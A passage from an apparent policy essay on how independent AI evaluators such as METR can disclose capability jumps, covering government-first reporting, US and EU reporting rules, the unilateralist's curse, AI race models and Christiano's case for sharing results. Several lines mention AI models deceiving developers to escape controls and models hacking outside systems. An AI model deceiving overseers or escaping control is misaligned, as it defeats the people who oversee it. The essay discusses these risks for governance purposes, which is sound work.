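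Anthropic had agreed to let METR check how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. During the visit, Anthropic used its control over access to stop the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR told readers about this. If Anthropic had been able to withdraw silently, as companies could from the four-company exercise, readers might never have known that a check was planned. But METR could only report that the check had been stopped, and the public still does not know how Anthropic divides its computing power.

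METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May it said that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion, and Anthropic still gave it access three months later. In November it criticised both the August report and the redactions. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would have had little reason to make these criticisms. But the public cannot tell whether METR softened or dropped others to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

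It isn't clear which answer a biased METR would have preferred. A finding of rapid acceleration makes Anthropic's technology look impressive to investors, but it also suggests the company needs stricter safeguards. METR was set up to study dangerous capabilities, so it might be inclined to find them. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and was surprised by what it found.

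The objection therefore seems right about METR's position, though there is no good evidence that this position changed the result. The objection also strengthens Cotra's argument. Unless readers can check the evidence themselves, they need to know a great deal about how independent the evaluator is. Anthropic made METR's independence matter more by redacting most of the key evidence, while keeping the power to decide whether METR could come back.

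An evaluator could reduce this dependence by agreeing with the company on the dates and minimum access for several assessments before it reports on the first. The company could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so publicly. METR's published terms for the November assessment include no such guarantee.

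## Telling governments first: a 2024 proposal and the laws since

Evaluators have good reasons to tell a government before the public. Officials could read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, and competitors still wouldn't see it. Officials can also warn hospitals and banks that an evaluator has never dealt with, and they may know from secret intelligence who is trying to misuse AI. In June 2024 a group of US policy researchers described how reporting to government first might work. California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to report certain things to officials, but their laws mostly don't cover outside evaluators.

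### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adapts the software world's practice of privately warning defenders first. A dual-use capability is one that could do serious harm but may also help defenders, such as skill at finding software flaws. The researchers interviewed 66 experts and revised their proposal as they went.

The plan has three roles. Finders discover the capability and report it to a coordinator. They include developers' own staff, contracted evaluators such as METR, government testers and independent researchers. The coordinator, ideally an office inside the US government, sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, the agencies and companies that can act on the danger, such as DNA manufacturers or the developer itself. Each type of risk would have a standing group led by one agency, so that the coordinator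 could alert everyone relevant at once.

The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible. They have time only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Each extra person who hears the news makes it more likely that attackers will find out. Attackers can get such a model once someone steals it, releases it openly or builds another one as good.

In the proposal's worked example, a company finds partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure on its own. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US agency that protects civilian networks. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile the company tightens its security and restricts how it deploys the model. Agencies then work with the company to find and patch flaws across several industries.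 A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

The early stages resemble what happened with Claude Mythos Preview, but in that case a competitor released a comparable model within weeks instead of a year, so private notice gave defenders much less time.

### Advice for independent researchers

In the hacking example, the developer finds the problem and reports it voluntarily. A second example, about biology, is closer to an outside evaluator's position. Academic researchers testing an AI tool before its release use better prompts and further training to get it to design dangerous viruses. They tell the developer, which would have to tell the coordinator if Congress made reporting mandatory. If the developer doesn't report the finding, the researchers can go to the coordinator themselves through a whistleblowing channel.

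Most of the practical advice on independent researchers is for developers. They should publish a policy that explains how to report a dangerous capability and roughly what counts as one, employ people who can assess the reports, and state how quickly they will respond. A researcher who can't find the right person to tell, or never gets an answer, is more likely to post the finding online, where attackers can read it too.

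The coordinator would offer a standard online form and could give established evaluators an electronic signature so that its staff would read their reports first. By the proposal's estimate, an office of 15 people could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million. That is cheap, but the estimate is based on the assumption that only five to ten companies will build the most advanced models.

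The researchers point out that there is no clear way to settle a disagreement between a developer and a contracted evaluator about how serious a finding is, which is when an evaluator would most need help. They recommend deadlines for telling the government, but none of their seven recommendations sets one for telling the public, so an evaluator could follow them all and still wait indefinitely to do so.

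### The unilateralist's curse

A coordinator could help with a problem that arises whenever several people can each publish the same secret. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five evaluators have separately discovered the same dangerous elicitation method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each of them is careful and has only a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. In general, with *n* evaluators who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, it is

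1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 20 evaluators, the chance rises to 88%. Whether the secret holds depends on the evaluator who most underestimates the danger. The same arithmetic helps explain why the PHP embargo was fragile. If each of 100 vendors had a 1% chance of releasing early, there was a 63% chance that at least one would.

The opposite mistake is to suppress a warning that people need. Suppose publication would do more good than harm, but each of the five evaluators has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous. If any of them can publish, the warning is suppressed only when all five make that mistake, whereas if one body decides for everyone, its mistake alone suppresses the warning. The table compares four ways of deciding.

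| Who decides | Chance of publishing when it is harmful | Chance of silence when a warning is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| One body decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree to publish | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote looks best by far, but only because the calculation assumes that the five evaluators make mistakes independently. Evaluators who read the same papers and use similar tests will often be wrong together, and then a vote helps much less. A vote also requires them to know about one another, which confidentiality agreements often prevent. A coordinator that receives all their reports could at least tell them that others have found the same thing.

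A government coordinator that could also forbid publication would be in the second row at best. A warning might then need approval from the developer, the coordinator and an agency. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, the public would miss a necessary warning 27% of the time. The US biosecurity board reversed its advice on the bird flu papers within months. If the board had held a binding veto and had not met again, its first judgment would have stood.

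The 2024 proposal describes its coordinator as a minimum channel that leaves finders free to talk to others, and it gives the coordinator no veto. This avoids the worst of the suppression problem, but it means the coordinator can only try to persuade an overconfident finder to wait.

### What developers must report

Congress has not created the proposed office. The closest thing in 2024 was an order by President Biden that required developers to give the government some test results, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York then passed their own laws.

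California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it much closer to California's law, and signed those changes in March 2026. The act and its deadline take effect on 1 January 2027.

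In the EU, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to fulfil them. The duties began in August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Rule | What the developer must report | To whom | By when |
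|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (large developers) | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The same office | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
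| EU AI Act | That a model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ training operations | The European Commission | Two weeks |
| EU code | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | The EU's AI Office | Normally by release |
| EU code | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The short deadlines all apply to incidents, and a capability jump doesn't count as one. Under California's definition, an incident usually requires that someone was hurt, for example because a thief misused a stolen model or the developer lost control of one. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but this doesn't count if a test was designed to provoke the deception. So no 15-day or 72-hour deadline starts when a model completes a simulated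 attack on a company's network for the first time.

California's government would eventually learn of such a result through the developer's next summary of internal risks or the report the developer publishes when it releases the model. The EU's two-week notice shows that a model is large but not what it can do. The code comes closest to requiring developers to report a jump, because a developer must update its risk report if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. But the developer decides whether it has such a reason, and an evaluator who disagrees has no formal role in that decision.

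The state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he and several AI companies have pressed Congress to override them.

### Whether any of this covers an evaluator

None of these rules requires an outside evaluator to report anything. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its emergency office, so an evaluator could use that channel, but only for such an incident.

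SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only a developer's employees who assess or manage safety risks. The developer can't punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities, or use a contract to stop them. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but the final law doesn't protect a METR researcher who sees the same danger during a visit. If the researcher reported it, the developer could sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement or not invite METR back.

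The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees and some individual contractors from retaliation for reporting a serious danger to public safety. That law might cover a freelancer whom a developer hires to test a model, but probably not an evaluation organisation or its staff, because they don't work for the developer.

EU law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, suppliers and the people who work for them, so an evaluator's employee who learned of a breach through a contract with the developer would probably qualify. But it protects only people who report breaches, and a developer doesn't break the law just because its model has improved. A whistleblower must normally go to the authorities before going public, unless the danger is imminent.

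The EU code of practice contains the only provision directly about outside evaluators. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their released models, and must not retaliate against them for testing the models or publishing what they find. The evaluators have to meet several conditions, including following the developer's disclosure policy. That policy cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the finding, unless publishing would materially increase the risk.

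AI evaluators already have a disclosure deadline of about six weeks. The exception weakens this deadline, because a developer could invoke it for the findings that matter most. The deadline also applies to models already on the market. If an evaluator finds a jump in an unreleased model, what it can disclose still depends on its contract, as it did for METR at Anthropic.

### Voluntary arrangements

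Companies have partly filled the gap by agreeing to warn one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement addresses companies' fear, identified in the 2024 proposal, that comparing test results could leak trade secrets or break competition law. But outside evaluators are not parties to it, and it doesn't commit members to telling the public anything.

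The US government also tests models itself, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such testing in 2024. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government evaluate new models before release, under terms renegotiated from the Biden years. If CAISI finds a jump, officials will know about it even if a confidentiality agreement stops an outside evaluator from telling them.

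In June Trump gave intelligence officials a larger role. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) ordered agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), an earlier draft had proposed 90 days, and the White House adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could take part without delaying releases.

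The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse does for flaws much of what the coordinator in the 2024 proposal would do for capabilities. An evaluator would know where to report a bug in PHP, but not where to report that a new model could discover hundreds of such bugs, because the order sets up a channel for developers and none for outside evaluators. The order also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a jump in virology or AI research capabilities.

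### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding".

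Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, and bring in an outsider to check it independently. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure problems were fixed. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the third promise, which is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

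Under this clause, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended, not what a model can do. If the company's monitoring detects a huge jump in hacking ability and the internal team records it properly, the controls have worked and the auditor may have nothing to criticise. Even an alarmed auditor would report to the board committee, since none of the four layers gives it a right to warn officials or the public.

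Reporting only to the company is risky. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent committee might have taken those warnings more seriously, but if it hadn't, the public would have had no way to know.

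The accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor or what counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might, for example, review controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave out the biggest risks. She runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who can do them, but her criticism is fair.

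The original accord also lacked dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in early December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will be signing the audit contracts within weeks, so now is a good time for evaluators to ask for the right to publish their findings, or at least to share them with CAISI.

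### What a government might do with a warning

The first worry about telling a government is that it will keep the warning secret. The June order classified the hacking test and its threshold. The administration also withheld the voluntary framework for reviewing models, though it was unclassified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

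Even the developer may not learn its own model's results. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that officials will share results only "as appropriate", and that a developer has little ability to challenge the NSA's decision. If an evaluator's public result contradicted the classified one, the evaluator would not know, and the government could not easily explain the difference.

An evaluator doesn't automatically lose control of its findings by sending them to the US government, which can generally classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls. Nuclear weapons design is an exception. The law restricts this information no matter who works it out, and the 2024 proposal warns that someone could face prosecution for prompting a model to reveal it. On other subjects, an evaluator that wants to publish later should finish its report before it accepts government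 money or signs a government confidentiality agreement.

Leaks are a second concern. The 2024 proposal reports that AI companies were reluctant to share results partly because they doubted others' security. A central office holding hundreds of reports on dangerous capabilities would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The proposal would limit each report to the information the coordinator needs to sort it, so an evaluator could usually leave out the prompts and transcripts.

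Governments may also want to use what they learn. The NSA protects government networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones. If an evaluator reported a model with exceptional hacking ability, the agency might prefer to use that ability before defenders fixed the flaws it could find. This is a conflict of interest, though that doesn't mean the agency has acted on it. The 2024 proposal would have told a coordinator first and then CISA, which only defends networks. That seems better than telling the NSA first.

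A report can also lead to restrictions on the developer. Wilson Sonsini considers a model with the NSA's designation a strong candidate for export controls. Some restrictions may be justified, but a developer that expects them has a reason to bar evaluators by contract from talking to officials.

The last danger is that nobody acts, since neither state law requires officials to do anything in particular about a report. California's emergency office will start publishing an anonymised annual summary in 2027, too late to help anyone prepare for a jump found this winter. The 2024 proposal notes that some risks, such as models that deceive people or escape control, don't clearly belong to any existing agency. Several of its experts also worried that a system built to respond to sudden jumps would miss a series of small improvements that together were just as dangerous.

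Telling two governments, for instance through CAISI and Britain's AISI, makes a warning less likely to be ignored or suppressed, but adds some risk of a leak. An evaluator could also tell officials from the start when it intends to publish the jump's existence and approximate size, so that an agency that wants a longer delay has to ask for one and give a reason. The evaluator can do this only if its contract with the developer allows it to contact officials and to publish, and so far no US law gives it either right.

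## Whether announcing a jump speeds up rivals

Rival developers also read evaluators' announcements, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting METR's evidence. Rivals can learn up to three things from an announcement, and each could change their behaviour in a different way.

Rivals may learn from an announcement that a capability is achievable. A company that had doubted a line of research might then put staff and money into it, and would find it easier to persuade investors to back the work. The effect depends on how surprising the news is, so a company whose next model is about to do the same thing learns almost nothing.

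Rivals may also learn how the developer achieved the jump. This helps them most directly, because they can copy what worked and skip the failed experiments. Most evaluators can't reveal this because they test a finished model and never see how the developer trained it. METR's team at Anthropic did see measurements from training, so the company had more reason to worry about that team's report than about a benchmark score.

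Finally, a rival may learn how far ahead the leader is by running the same benchmark on its own unreleased model. It might then skip safety tests to catch up, or decide that it can't catch up and has no reason to hurry. Researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models of a race.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

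Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. With enmity 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and so an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance.

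The formula follows from the second team's options. When the lead is 0.1 and the leader's safety is 0.2, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.1, and winning that way is worth just under 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, the second team could win with safety just under 0.2. Winning would then be worth just under 0.2 to the second team, more than the 0.15 it would get from letting the leader win, so it would take the risk.

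If each team knows only its own capability, the leader can't adjust to the size of its lead. With two teams, each sets its safety at its capability divided by 1 + *e*, again up to 1. If the leader's capability is 0.9 and enmity *e* is 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%, whatever the other team's capability. Publishing both capabilities halves that chance to 20% if the second team is well behind at 0.5, but doubles it to 80% if the second team is close at 0.8.

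The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher maximum capability makes skill more important, since a team that drops every precaution still gains only one point.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
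| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The paper's abstract goes too far in concluding that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. In the first row, making both teams' capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, and Armstrong and colleagues later acknowledge that this can happen when enmity is low and skill matters little. Extra competitors can outweigh that benefit. With five teams instead of two, the risk with public capabilities is 67% rather than 42%, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability.

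### When luck helps decide the winner

In that model the highest score always wins, but research is less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker of two countries win sometimes. If a country leads by *d*, after subtracting what it gives up for safety, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead produces a win. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. When *m* is 1, the same leads give 52% and 62%.

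Sharing information about capabilities then has two opposite effects. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, while countries that discover they are close cut safety sharply. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive and the countries are very hostile. In the example the paper plots, with enmity at 0.9, sharing information makes the race more dangerous once *m* reaches 6. Below that, it makes the race safer, because cutting corners improves a country's chances of winning too little to justify the danger.

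AI development may be fairly decisive by the paper's criteria. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one and researchers can predict what their efforts will achieve. AI developers can predict this reasonably well, and METR's time horizons have followed a steady trend. This puts AI closer to the conditions under which openness is dangerous, though nobody has measured *m* for any real race.

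The paper also tests its ideas against history, including a case in which a public demonstration sped up a rival that was close behind. The United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had given the American one low priority. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 surprised his government, which revived its delayed project and had a satellite in orbit about four months later.

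The missile race of the same period went differently. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and knew the Soviets had only 4. An independent count in 1957 might have prevented some of this buildup, which is an argument for having outside evaluators check AI companies' claims about their own models. But the Americans went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which fits badly with the theory that a country will slow down when it knows it is well ahead.

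### Where AI developers differ

Both race models fix each competitor's capability before the race begins. In them, news can make competitors more or less careful, but it can't help any of them raise money or copy a method. The models can therefore show when rivals might cut corners, but not whether an announcement makes them faster, which was Anthropic's stated worry.

Both also assume a single race with one winner. AI companies release new models every few months, so a company that comes second with one can try again with the next. The runner-up's model can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this in a second version of their model, where the loser's precautions count too. Each side then accepts the full loss of speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.5 and neither side knows its own or its rival's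 capabilities, each chooses a safety level a quarter lower than in the first version, unless both were already fully safe there.

These models also unrealistically assume that either all developers learn each other's capabilities or none do. If an evaluator publishes the leading company's score, a rival can compare it with its own secret results, while the leader still doesn't know how close the rival is. The safest case in the table, in which developers don't know even their own capabilities, isn't available because they constantly test their own models.

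Precautions don't always slow a company down. Anthropic could offer a Mythos-class model to the public in June 2026 only because it had built filters for it. Customers and regulators may also insist on safeguards, but the models of AI races include neither group.

Even the effect of a large lead is uncertain. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of countries racing to deploy a risky technology, a country that is behind holds off until it catches up if the two are only moderately hostile. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the broader result, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. An evaluator would therefore need to know how hostile the rivals are to each other before predicting whether announcing a big lead will calm them.

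### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano, who helped start the evaluation team that became METR, wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* in 2023 at the team's request. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks, their results, and what AI agents do well and badly. If details of an agent's design were hard to separate from the results, he would publish those too, even if the design might slightly improve on the best existing agents.

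Christiano accepted that sharing this information could speed up AI. People who had underestimated the technology might invest more in it, and researchers who understood a weakness might fix it. But he estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as this harm, though he called this a wild guess.

The main benefit is that people are less likely to be surprised. A developer that underestimates its model probably won't guard it well enough against theft. Governments respond to dangerous abilities, and without a serious accident, test results may be their best evidence of them. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly believes its model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the overall risk by tens of percent.

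He gave several reasons for thinking the harm was smaller. People who build these models already know their abilities from daily use, so published results mostly inform everyone else. The companies most eager to move fast were already short of chips and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would not speed them up much. Useful ideas also tend to occur to several people at once. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that the model did better if it reasoned in steps.

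Christiano's most unusual argument is that some of the lost time comes back, because companies that make the easy improvements to AI agents now will have fewer left to make later. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day in this way would slow it by half a day afterwards, and that a day of safety research would be worth at least twice as much once AI was very powerful. If it were worth exactly twice as much, the gain and the loss would cancel out. But he considered a later slowdown of anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days plausible, and at 0.2 days the loss would be larger.

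That argument has weakened since 2023. It assumes there will be enough time later to recover the time lost now. If AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, less of that time remains. In 2023, Christiano himself thought that faster progress had become harmful on balance. The argument about surprise doesn't have this problem, because people need accurate information more when they have less time to react.

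### Objections and replies

Some readers disputed the idea that a slower pace later makes up for lost time. That depends on the next big jump not being catastrophic, and one commenter thought there was a real chance that it would be, in which case a slower pace afterwards would be worth nothing.

Christiano thought that agents that reason in readable steps were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, so he worried less about helping developers improve them. Others disputed this, and one critic expected companies to train agents on whole tasks by rewarding success, which would make their reasoning harder to check. Christiano replied that he would bet that the gap between a model's snap answers and its step-by-step reasoning would grow, and that training on whole tasks would add little.

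Both sides were partly right. Models such as o3 do gain a great deal from reasoning in steps, but companies produced that gain largely by rewarding success, as the critic had predicted. This matters less for disclosure, because the critic supported sharing test results despite being less optimistic about agents than Christiano, who had pointed out that someone could hold both views.

Another worry was that developers would compete for the top score. One reader suggested that evaluators publish only the best result on each task, without naming the model that achieved it. The evaluation team replied that it had done something similar by publishing how many agents completed each task. METR now names each model on its time-horizon chart. An evaluator who feared a race could go back to the older method, but the public would then not know which company to question.

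Another suggestion was that evaluators ask whether someone else would soon have tried the same thing. If so, an evaluator gives away little by trying it first and reporting the result. If the evaluator has built a better agent than anyone else was about to build, publishing the design could speed up the field. Evaluators can't always tell which case they are in, but they can use the question to distinguish a test score, which a developer could easily produce for itself, from a new elicitation method.

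A stronger objection is that publishing the kind of internal data METR saw at Anthropic could point rivals towards the right line of research and help them raise very large sums. Christiano's essay mainly concerns tests of existing models, so it doesn't answer this objection.

He did address the unilateralist's curse, agreeing that a small group should not publish against the consensus about the risk, but he believed that most people who studied AI safety supported sharing. He said he would become more sceptical if a majority in a relevant community opposed it.

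### How quickly rivals caught up

Reasoning models provide one test of these arguments. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but gave few details of the training and hid the model's full reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November, and released R1, which roughly matched o1, on 20 January 2025.

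Ten weeks is very little time to start from nothing, so DeepSeek had probably done related work already. But DeepSeek also learned from o1 that the approach worked, and it now had a score to aim for. The dates alone can't show how much the earlier work and o1 each contributed.

The effect of publishing a method is easier to see. DeepSeek released R1's weights with a paper on how it trained the model. Within weeks, university researchers were reproducing parts of the work with much smaller models, which they could not have done from a benchmark score.

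The case of Claude Mythos Preview is clearer because the gap was short. Five weeks after the draft announcement leaked, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was doing about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and without the limit it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

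A company can't develop a model like GPT-5.5 in five weeks, so OpenAI must have been working on it well before the leak. The leak also described what Mythos Preview could do, not how to build it. The news may have affected GPT-5.5's release date or advertising, but parallel work explains the model's ability much better than imitation does.

Developers of open-weight models had more time to react. In July, AISI estimated that these models were four to seven months behind in hacking, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The April announcement could have caused some of that narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, based its estimate on a different index and a later model, GLM-5.3.

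The gap doesn't seem to have closed much since. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI found that the model performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, and concluded that the gap had broadly held. If news of Mythos had given open-weight developers a large push, they should have gained on the leaders.

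This is only weak evidence that the announcement made no difference. The leaders were speeding up, so anyone who stayed the same number of months behind them was speeding up as well. Published methods, more computing power and help from AI could all explain that speedup. Some developers may also train their models on answers from the leaders' models, which they can do once those models are released, whether or not an evaluator has announced the scores.

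Evaluators could collect better evidence by measuring the gap at regular intervals and checking whether it changes after each announcement. They already have some of the data. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares how well an earlier Kimi model and other models build working attacks, and gives a confidence interval for each score.

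How hard a jump is to copy also matters. Chainguard apparently found the secret PHP flaw in one night after hearing that something was wrong with PHP. Searching a program for flaws takes few resources, so the hint saved most of the work. Building a leading AI model takes many months and an enormous number of chips, and knowing that someone else has done it saves only a small part of that work. But if a jump comes from better elicitation, rivals and attackers may be able to try the same thing overnight with a model they already have. Evaluators should therefore be more careful with news that an existing model can do more than people thought than with news that a company has trained a better one.

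### Warnings and calls to slow down

Competitors can also respond to a warning by agreeing to pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all leading developers halt certain research and development whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They would resume only after analysing those capabilities and taking adequate precautions. Armstrong and colleagues likewise suggest agreements that would let teams escape a dangerous race. Keeping the finding secret from competitors would rule out this response.

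In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down. METR had not yet reported on the company, so its assessment can't have prompted him. Still, an evaluator would fear that news of a jump makes companies speed up, and here a leading company responded to its own progress by asking for a slowdown.

Rivals had reason to be suspicious of a request to slow down, because a company that is ahead benefits if everyone slows down together. Evidence from an outside evaluator could make such a request more believable, but it would need to cover several companies, since learning only about the leader won't reassure a rival.

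Outsiders seem to have learned more from METR's November assessment than rivals did. Mowshowitz reported that it led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But Mowshowitz noted that the finding matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. This fits Christiano's claim that people who build AI learn the least from published results.

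Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed his shared limits the same month, and Anthropic responded with its own training curve. It is not known whether METR's report influenced either company, and neither step commits anyone to slowing down. Some sceptics doubt that developers have a workable plan for when dangerous capabilities arrive, and would rather put hard limits on AI now than wait for evaluators to find those capabilities.
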